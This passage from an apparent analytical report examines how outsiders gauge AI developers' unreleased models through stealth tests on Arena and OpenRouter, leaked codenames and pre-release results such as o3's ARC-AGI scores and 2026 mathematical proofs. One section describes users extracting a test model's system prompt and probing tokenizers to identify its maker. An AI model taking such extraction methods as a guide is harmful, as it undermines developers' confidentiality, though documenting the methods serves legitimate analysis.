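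Minor versions have the same effect. Suppose a company starts releasing two half-sized updates every four months instead of one large one. It will appear to be moving twice as fast and to have twice as many unreleased models, though neither its progress nor its lag has changed. Only the scores can show how big each step is. Fable 5.1 was a minor version, but it scored 4.7 AECI points above Fable 5, a gain almost as large as the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's separate scale.

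A developer that releases a distilled model may have an unreleased one that is much older and stronger, since it must have had the larger model first. If staff get the large model in January and the small one in April, and customers get the small one in May, customers are one month behind staff on the small model, but the company has had a stronger model for four months. Outsiders who know that a product is distilled can infer that a stronger model exists, but developers often don't disclose that a product is distilled.

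An average release lag leaves out models that never reach customers. 新智元 lists one that Anthropic trained in 2022, before its first public Claude, and another, Model 2, from July 2026. Model 2 scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates that gap to about a month of progress but considers this a low estimate, because Anthropic may not have trained an internal tool in all the general skills that the index measures. Fable 5.1 overtook Model 2 on the index in August. If Mowshowitz is right, Model 2 could still have been Anthropic's better research tool after that, which release dates would not have revealed.

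## Anonymous test models and leaked names

Developers often let the public use a model days or weeks before its release, under a name that hides who made it. Such a *stealth model* is better evidence than a rumour because outsiders can try it. The names of unreleased models also leak by accident, for example in an app's code.

### How public tests of unreleased models work

The best-known place for these tests is Arena, a website that university researchers launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then shows the models' names, using codenames such as mona-lisa-1 for unreleased ones.

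Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating players' strength from wins and losses. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores, *S*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

With a 100-point lead, A wins 64% of the votes. With an 11-point lead it wins just under 52%, which is hard to tell from a tie.

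LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, set out the rules for unreleased models in March 2024. A model counts as unreleased if its weights are not open and no public service offers it. The site gives it an anonymous label, collects votes until its score settles or the developer withdraws it, and shares the result privately with the developer. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), require at least 1,000 votes for a stable score and let any developer test several variants of a model before release, as far as Arena's systems allow.

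The public leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, so outsiders don't see a stealth model's score. Anyone who quotes one probably made it up or copied it from someone who did. In August 2026, blogs gave mona-lisa-1 a score of 1,393 for generating images and 1,467 for editing them. *GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3?* (2026), an audit of the evidence by a company that makes slides with AI, could not trace either number to a source.

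Arena has one exception for models that are about to come out. A developer can get a score onto the leaderboard before release if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks of the score and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. Rivals that see the promise know the release date to within two weeks, but by then the developer has given up its anonymity.

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Some of those companies offer unreleased models there anonymously for a limited time. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026, users pay nothing for these models. In return, OpenRouter may pass their requests and the answers to the developer, which may train on them if this is stated in the model's listing. OpenRouter can withhold the developer's name, and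 either company can end the test without notice.

For an analyst, OpenRouter and Arena differ mainly in the access they give. On OpenRouter, a program can send a stealth model thousands of questions, enough to run a whole benchmark, while a tester on Arena has to keep voting and hope that the model appears. Testers looking for the two codenamed image models of August 2026 met one in about 10% of battles. However, OpenRouter's terms forbid reverse engineering and the publication of confidential technical information about a model's performance.

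Developers get feedback from people who don't know whose model they are judging, along with realistic requests to learn from. If the model does badly, few people will connect it with the company. Users get free early access. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*. OpenRouter gets traffic. One stealth model, Pony Alpha, processed more than 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on its first day there in February 2026, according to *How to Use GLM-5.3-Flash*.

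### How outsiders work out who made a model

The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. On 29 April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Arena, and users got it to print what looked like its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before every conversation. According to this text, the model was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and its knowledge ended in November 2023. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, the software developer Willison (2024) copied out the prompt but warned that system prompts don't have to be true. A developer can write a false one, and a model can also name the wrong company because it learned from text produced by another company's model.

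Even a truthful answer from a model may be too vague to identify the company that made it. A model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. When Reuters questioned it for *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese. Many developers guessed that it was the next system from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, but the news site Decrypt later reported that it came from Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker.

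Error messages are better evidence because nobody writes them to mislead. When too many people used gpt2-chatbot at once, the server behind it returned a standard "too many requests" error containing details specific to OpenAI's platform. By 7 May, eight days after the first sighting, this had established that OpenAI made the model. Willison's *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* also records that the model later came back as im-also-a-good-gpt-chatbot, and that users could no longer choose to talk to it and had to wait for it to come up at random.

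Hosts have since learned to remove these traces. In Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a member of OpenRouter's team describes preparing an unreleased OpenAI model for testing. The team had about a day to find everything that could identify the maker. It rewrote the error messages and replaced the message identifiers, since OpenAI's begin with a recognisable prefix. So a lack of revealing error messages is no longer evidence against any particular company. Even a revealing message is only evidence of whose servers run the model, and a developer could in principle rent servers from another company.

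OpenRouter's team could not hide every clue to a model's identity. A model reads text in tokens, and each family of models splits text into tokens differently. If a tester sends an unusual string and the service charges for seven tokens, the tester can check which known models would also split it into seven. A few dozen such strings can rule out most candidates. Models also differ in how they format a request to use an outside tool, such as a search engine. Users of the disguised OpenAI model noticed both clues and posted about them. The team had expected this and had wanted to keep the secret only for a two-week trial.

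Technical habits are less reliable clues to who made a model when companies borrow from each other. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines an attention design in the style of Moonshot's Kimi models with another component in the style of DeepSeek's. A tester who recognised either design could have named the wrong company. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also mislead testers, because anyone can reuse one that a company has published.

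Testers can also estimate a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, by asking about events month by month until the answers fail. The developer cannot have finished pretraining before the latest events in the data, so the cutoff limits how old the model can be. But it is a poor way to identify the developer. Hunter Alpha's cutoff was May 2025, which seemed to fit DeepSeek and so strengthened the mistaken theory that DeepSeek had made it.

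Measurements of a model's knowledge cutoff can be unreliable, as they were for mona-lisa-1, an image model that Arena users first reported on 9 August 2026. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday, in *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026), put its cutoff at December 2025, the same as for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. *GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3?* cites a tester who found that its knowledge stopped before September 2025, at least three months earlier. Both results led people to suspect a reworked version of an existing model instead of a new one, but an old cutoff doesn't rule out a large improvement, because retraining an old base model with much better methods would also leave the cutoff unchanged.

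Images and sound can also carry a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people can't. OpenAI lets anyone upload a file and check it for a watermark called SynthID and for signed metadata in a format called C2PA. A single account on X reported that some images from mona-lisa-1 tested positive for the watermark. A positive result is good evidence that OpenAI's systems produced or edited an image, but the audit could not recheck the report because the original image was no longer available.

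A positive result does not identify the model. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that a SynthID check may return no model name, and according to OpenAI's help pages, a positive result means only that one of its tools probably processed the file. C2PA metadata can name the model and the time of creation, but nobody published any from mona-lisa-1. A negative result is even less informative, because screenshotting, cropping or converting an image can erase the marks, and the tool doesn't detect other companies' models.

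### What the models turned out to be

The outcomes below show how many days of warning each test gave. For models that nobody has officially linked to a product, the number of days is based on the popular guess.

| Test name | First seen | Evidence about the maker | Outcome | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | 29 April 2024 | System prompt, then an error message from OpenAI's platform | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 14 days |
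| Summit | Late July 2025 | Users' guesses | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | About 2 weeks |
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Users' guesses | Z.ai's GLM-5, 11 February 2026 | At most 10 days |
| maskingtape-alpha and two others | 5 or 6 April 2026 | Users' guesses | GPT Image 2, 21 April 2026 | 15 or 16 days |
| mona-lisa-1 | 9 August 2026 | OpenAI watermark | Unconfirmed; ChatGPT Images 2.5 came out on 8 September 2026 | 30 days |
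| luna-lisa-alpha | 20 August 2026 | Similar name | Unconfirmed; same release | 19 days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Technical comparisons | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, 26 August 2026 | 6 days |

Willison guessed that gpt2-chatbot was a preview of something like "GPT 4.5", since it seemed better than GPT-4 Turbo in places but not good enough to be GPT-5. The model was actually an early version of GPT-4o. The size of the improvement was easier to judge than the name, and estimating a hidden margin depends on the size.

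In the summer of 2025, Arena users came across models called Zenith, Summit and Lobster and suspected they were versions of GPT-5. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Arena confirmed that Summit was a version of it.

Ox Alpha is the best example of users correctly identifying an anonymous model. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) dates the listing to 20 August. Users first suggested that the model came from Microsoft, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Google or Alibaba, then ruled them out by comparing technical details. Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, had come out on 14 August and accepted only text, while Ox Alpha also accepted images and video. Users concluded that Ox Alpha must be an unreleased relative of GLM-5.3 and called it "GLM-5.3 Flash" days before Z.ai did. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 26 August.

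The most interesting thing outsiders learned from identifying Ox Alpha's maker was that a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 was coming. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared. They did not uncover a hidden lead, because GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller model whose main selling point is its low cost. It has 320 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and uses 18 billion of them at a time. The earlier GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion at a time.

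It is still unclear which model mona-lisa-1 was. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a new image model on 8 September, with two versions for programmers, Sunburst and Flare. *GPT Image 2.5 Release Date and Current Status* (2026), by EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, found no mention of the codename in OpenAI's launch post, model descriptions or safety document. Arena has not named the model's maker. The model may have been Sunburst, Flare or a variant that OpenAI dropped.

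Forecasts of the release date were poor. The three models with "tape" in their names had appeared about 15 days before GPT Image 2, so *GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3?* counted 15 days from 9 August and predicted a release on 24 August. It rightly called this pattern-matching. The model was released on 8 September, 15 days later than predicted. Counting from luna-lisa-alpha instead would have given 4 September, four days early, but nobody could have known in advance which of the two codenames to count from.

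The name luna-lisa-alpha also misled people. OpenAI had text models called Sol, Terra and Luna at the time, and Luna was the cheap one, so some testers expected a low-cost image model. OpenAI did release a faster version alongside a more precise one, but no evidence links luna-lisa-alpha to either.

Most of these warnings come around two weeks before release, while staff typically have a model for roughly two to six months before release. The public therefore tends to first see a stealth model late in this period. GPT-4o's outside testers, for example, had started about eight weeks before gpt2-chatbot appeared on Arena. An analyst who assumed the model was new when it was first sighted would have missed at least four-fifths of the time it had existed before release.

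The table also leaves out tests that never led to a release. People remember a codename when a famous product follows it. If a developer tries a model on Arena, dislikes the votes and abandons it, the codename usually disappears without anyone learning what the model was. A given stealth model is therefore less likely to be on sale within a month than the table suggests.

### One codename may be one of dozens

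In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used private tests on Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes there. They combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

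"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, all in March 2025, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta models on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. The collected battles included the models' answers about their own identity, so the count probably relies partly on self-description, which can be unreliable. Even if the count is off by several models, an outsider who took each codename for a new generation would have thought Meta was dozens of generations ahead, but Meta then released a single family, Llama 4.

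One of Google's experimental Gemini models took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI regained it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. No company trains a new frontier model in a week. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could retake the lead this quickly without testing several variants at the same time.

The paper's main complaint is about scores. If a developer tests *N* variants and publishes only the best, the published score will tend to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck:

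E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

Here β̂_k is the measured score of variant *k*, and E is the average over many repetitions. The inequality holds whenever there are at least two variants and the scores vary at all. How much it matters depends on how widely they vary.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this gain. Its summary of the simulation gives about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its detailed description gives about 50 points from testing 20, even though more variants should produce a larger gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The standard deviation would therefore have to be about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second.

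Arena replied that the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and the arithmetic supports this objection. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. In the formula above, 11 points corresponds to 1.6 extra votes per hundred.

Singh and colleagues also ran real tests, submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap could be chance. This doesn't refute the paper's argument that a developer can pick the luckier result. Singh and colleagues then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with margins of error that also overlap slightly.

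The dispute is partly about two effects, luck and voters' real preferences. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, and Arena is probably right that its effect is small for a model with thousands of votes. But variants can also differ in ways that voters like, such as a friendlier tone, and more votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a problem for anyone trying to measure a rival's hidden margin, because the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

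In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was an experimental version of a model called Maverick, different from the version that people could download. Anyone who judged Meta's progress by that entry would have been judging a model that Meta did not release. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

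Data from Arena can help with this kind of tuning. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model that differed only in how much Arena data they included. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that another AI model, not people, judges the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not carry over to people's votes. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at answering Arena users' questions without knowing more about the subjects that MMLU covers.

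Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also noted that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It did promise to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and its current rules include that statement. Under those rules, Arena also marks the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

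It is sensible to treat several codenames that appear together as one project until evidence suggests otherwise. If two of them clearly differ in quality, the better one is the more useful guide to what the developer can do, though it may be too expensive to sell. An impression from a few chats is weak evidence of research ability, so it is safer to use tests with answers that a computer can check, where the host allows them.

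### Names in app code and draft documents

Before a model launches, engineers add its menu entry and pop-up announcement to the app and hide both behind a switch that the company will turn on later. A browser has to download much of a website's code to run it, so anyone patient enough can read the hidden parts.

According to EvoLink, people reading the code of OpenAI's website on 3 September 2026 reported a disabled announcement labelled *imagegen25*. It described a major upgrade to image creation, with better results and faster generation. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 five days later. The company has not commented on the label, but the number, subject and timing all fit the release. The announcement was a more accurate clue to the release date than either Arena codename, though it appeared much later.

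An analyst who finds no trace of a new model in OpenAI's public code, model catalogue or price list can't rule out a launch that week. On 22 August, *GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3?* reported that OpenAI's public programming libraries listed no image model newer than GPT Image 2, and that a search of the company's public code found neither "gpt-image-2.5" nor "gpt-image-3". OpenAI released the new model 17 days later. EvoLink checked the catalogue, price list and libraries on 4 September, four days before the release, and also found nothing. OpenAI updated the catalogue and price list on release day.

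Cloud companies that sell other developers' models also have to set up listings before release, and a model's name can appear there too early. Draft announcements in unsecured files can reveal more, because they may describe what the model does and how its maker compares it with earlier ones. But a draft is unfinished advertising, so the name may change and the claims may become stronger or weaker. The company may also release the model only to selected partners, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

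A real leak is also hard to tell from an invented one, because version numbers are easy to guess. OpenAI had already used the name GPT Image 1.5, so people could have come up with "GPT Image 2.5" without seeing it anywhere. By late August, websites were offering access to a model of that name, although OpenAI had not released one. Reposts of a screenshot add no new evidence, even when there are hundreds of them. A leaked name is most credible when several people can inspect the same code or file for themselves.

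### What a sighting reveals about the hidden margin

Stealth models and leaked names usually point to a product about to be released, and seldom reveal a company's strongest model. A developer that offers a model to strangers must be able to run it for many people at once and be willing to let rivals study its answers. A company that wants to keep a model for its own research has good reason to avoid this, and it does not need a pop-up announcement for a model that customers will never see.

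Exceptions include Pony Alpha, which was Z.ai's then-flagship GLM-5, and Summit, which was GPT-5. A company testing its next flagship may have nothing much better in-house, especially if it is small and releases its best work quickly. But outsiders can't tell from the test, because it would look the same if the company had already started using a successor.

An analyst can use a stealth model to estimate the minimum size of a company's hidden margin. Suppose that a company's best public model scores 157 on the ECI, and a stealth model that is almost certainly the same company's scores 160 on the same benchmarks. The hidden margin is then at least 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If the stealth model scores only 150, the minimum is zero, because the model is weaker than the company's best public one. Neither result limits how large the margin could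 be.

This calculation works only if the analyst has identified the right company and has a comparable score. An analyst who accepted the popular guess about Hunter Alpha would have credited DeepSeek with Xiaomi's progress. The guess that mona-lisa-1 came from OpenAI was probably right, but better pictures are little help in estimating how good OpenAI's unreleased models were at programming or research.

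The absence of an anonymous test model is even weaker evidence, since developers don't have to test their models in public. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *Stealth* page listed only one model, Crouton Alpha, but other companies may also have had unreleased models. Crouton Alpha was a lightweight model for repetitive, high-volume work, and its listing included a suggestion that programmers combine it with a stronger model. An analyst who identified its maker would have learned mostly about that company's next cheap product.

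## Results announced before a model is released

Developers sometimes publish an unreleased model's results, such as a test score, an exam result or a mathematical proof. Stealth models tend to be close to launch, but an announced result can come from a company's strongest model. Outsiders can't try that model, though, and they see only the results the company chooses to show.

### What a verified result proves

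If a company's model found a correct proof on 16 October, the result sets a lower bound on the company's ability from that date onwards, since the company has presumably kept the model. The company may have had something better at the time. The bound holds even if the company announced the result purely for publicity.

Mathematics gives the firmest bounds because anyone can check a proof. Many recent proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A benchmark score is firm only if an outsider ran the test. Even when a proof is correct, outsiders usually have only the developer's word for its date, the computing power used and the amount of human help.

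The bound applies to the model together with everything that helped it, including tools, computing power and people. The best evidence of a lead is therefore that a public model failed on the same problem with the same help. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes an expert who had made little progress with GPT-5.5 on a problem about quantum games that OpenAI's unreleased model then solved. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI may have used more computing power.

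A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a model solves each problem with probability *p* and its developer tries *N* problems, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that solves 2% of problems has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, about the same as the 89% chance for a model that solves 20% and gets ten tries. If the developer announces one success and doesn't disclose the failures, outsiders can't tell these models apart.

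The difference may hardly matter to the developer in mathematics, because a proof checker can easily reject the failures. It matters a lot in work that a computer can't check, such as writing a research plan, where staff using the weaker model would have to find the one good answer in fifty themselves.

### OpenAI's o3, from preview to product

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The December scores were far above those of any model on sale. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The preview version of o3 scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, ran this test itself, so the scores gave rivals a reliable lower bound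 on what the unreleased model could do.

OpenAI also announced 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and a rating of 2727 on the programming contest site Codeforces. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that the Codeforces result came from a vote among an undisclosed number of answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported more than 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that o3 reached this score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computation on each question.

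BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize first put the cost of o3's ARC-AGI score at about $3,000 per puzzle for the strongest setting, then raised its estimate to perhaps $30,000. At the higher figure, one run through the test's 100 puzzles would cost $3 million.

The version of o3 that customers got in April scored 41% on the same puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using this number because the model tended to finish easier puzzles first.

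OpenAI confirmed that the model it released in April was different from the preview. The released model could read images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The preview had also used more computation per question than customers could buy. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly. Some of the preview's December score may therefore have come from training on that kind of puzzle.

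o3's score on FrontierMath dropped similarly. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published a score of about 10% for the released model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports Epoch AI's suggestion that the scores might differ because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computation per question or a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure may have covered 180 problems, while Epoch AI's covered 290.

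The change of problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains the smaller one, a model that solved those 45 and failed every added problem would still score 15.5% on the larger set. The rest of the drop would have to come from the model, the software, the computation or chance.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the December figure. OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Most of the problems are secret, so the public can't judge how hard the solved ones were. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that a model could jump from 30% to 60% either by doing research-level mathematics or by solving more of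 the problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple, and that the only way to tell was to wait for the release and try the model.

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3 gave a sound lower bound on what the company could do with almost no limit on cost, but it was much too high as a forecast of the product. A model called o3 went on sale four months later, but customers waited about a year for the performance shown in the preview, until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025 for about $12 a puzzle.

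### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 42 points. On 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the problems and scored 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contest's time limits without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI added that it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for many months. GPT-5, which it released in August, was a different model.

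Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, and the contest's own graders confirmed it. Its system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once. The company had trained the model further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. Neither company published how much it had spent on computation.

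Google DeepMind said it would give the model to selected testers and then to subscribers. On 1 August it released a faster version of Deep Think to customers on its most expensive plan. In the company's tests, this version reached only bronze level on the same exam. The gold-medal version went to a small group of mathematicians. An analyst who went only by the product's name would have concluded that the gold-medal model reached subscribers after eleven days. By February 2026 Google was reporting gold-level results for the version of Deep Think available to subscribers.

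DeepSeek matched this result sooner, with a model that anyone could download. It released DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems, on 27 November 2025, about four months after the two announcements. DeepSeek had built the model specifically for mathematics, so the result did not mean that the company had caught up in general.

The strongest evidence against a large hidden lead came within days of the contest. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang wrote a program that made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, repeatedly check and repair its own proofs. With this program, the model solved five problems, at first with short hints on two of them. When the testing site MathArena had run the same model in a simpler way, it scored about 13 points out of 42, below the bronze threshold.

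Both companies' announcements were true and the lower bounds were real, but much of the apparent gap between internal and public models came from how people used them. Huang and Yang had an advantage because they knew that an AI system had solved these problems, or could guess that one might. Still, their result shows that a fair comparison must account for supporting software as well as computation per question.

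### The proofs of autumn 2026

A year later, unreleased models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Around the beginning of August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The tokens for all ten results would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an existing OpenAI model. People and the model then wrote the papers together.

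On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The paper described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had only just gone on sale. Training had begun only on 28 August, and the model produced the proof on 5 September. A model's results can therefore set a lower bound on a lab's capabilities long before the model's training ends.

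The group of agents that found the proof ran about 10,000 copies at a time for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Staff gave different groups different versions of the question, moved agents to this problem from others when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public rates. At the same $50 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's true running cost is unknown.

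The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, holds that a wave can be extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The crucial step was a new auxiliary differential equation.

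OpenAI then asked outside experts how to publish the proof, and on their advice it released the AI-written text directly on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. It is less clear what people contributed before 18 October, or how much computation the proof took. For an earlier batch of results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported average computation equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. A problem as hard as local smoothing could have taken far more.

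The same announcement included a physics result about the equations of the strong nuclear force. 杨 reports that experts were still reviewing it, whereas Lean had already checked the mathematics and computer science. Until reviewers accept the physics result, it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the model.

**Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm.** The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can take values that make the formula true. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for *n* variables grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some constant *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method that counts all the solutions in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

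An internal research version of Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation and posted the paper on 27 October. They labelled the text as mainly AI-generated and said that humans understood "some parts" of it. At Astra's public price, 14 million tokens would cost $700, about 1/9,000 of the Navier–Stokes bill, though the token count may cover only the run that worked.

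OpenAI had announced its own refutation of the hypothesis a day earlier. When two companies solve the same problem at about the same time, their results set the same lower bound on what their models can do. Either company could still be well ahead of the other, because its model might have been able to solve a much harder problem.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The decisive work was apparently done in one night, five days earlier. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running four separate computer checks, which all finished without errors on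 21 November.

Alpöge had prepared for this problem since student days. The proof started from two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Alpöge steered Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude then did most of the rest. The proof therefore gives a lower bound on what Claude and an expert can do together. It is unclear how much computing the proof took, but 17 million lines at ten tokens each would come to 170 million tokens, twelve times the 3-SAT figure, unless scripts generated much of the code.

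An earlier attempt suggests that human guidance mattered. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude to work on the same hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a lesser result, a new lower bound. The two sessions used 31 million tokens. By November the company had a proof, but an expert was guiding the model by then, and the model itself may have improved. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, so they can't treat the difference as a measure of three months of AI progress.

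It is not known whether a released model could have found any of these three proofs, and the announcements have made this harder to test. A model with internet access can now look the proofs up, and later models will probably see them in training. Even a model that has read nothing about them gets a valuable hint if the tester asks it to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true. A fair test would put a neutral question to a model that has no internet access and a knowledge cutoff before the announcements.

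### How long customers wait

The table gives both delays for each case. Where nobody has matched a result directly, the last column records what is known about the model.

| Result | Found | Announced | Result to announcement | Announcement to comparable public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 | By December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | Not published | About 12 months; the released o3 came after 4 months but scored lower |
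| OpenAI's Olympiad score | 15–19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | At most 4 days | Days, with a public Gemini model and extra software; 4 months for DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| Google DeepMind's Olympiad score | 15–21 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | At most 6 days | 11 days for a weaker Deep Think; at most 7 months for one at gold level |
| Ten results by Astra | Not published | About 1 August 2026 | Not published | At most 6 weeks, if the public Astra is as good as the internal version |
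| Navier–Stokes | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 3 days | Model still unreleased on 6 October |
| Local smoothing | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 days | Unknown |
| 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 11 days | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 15 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | About 5 days | Model still unreleased on 24 November |

Where both dates are known, companies announced their results within two weeks. An announcement is therefore much fresher evidence about an internal model than a product launch is. The short delays may partly reflect competition, since a company that waits can lose the credit. However, the table can't include results that companies haven't announced.

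The wait for public access varies far more, from days to a year. Cost may explain some of the difference. The model that produced the ten results at $200 each was on sale within six weeks, while customers waited a year for performance that matched the o3 preview's scores, which cost up to $30,000 a puzzle. If that pattern holds, the ability behind a $700 algorithm should reach the public sooner than the ability behind a $6.5 million proof. But two cases are weak evidence, and companies also hold models back for reasons other than cost.

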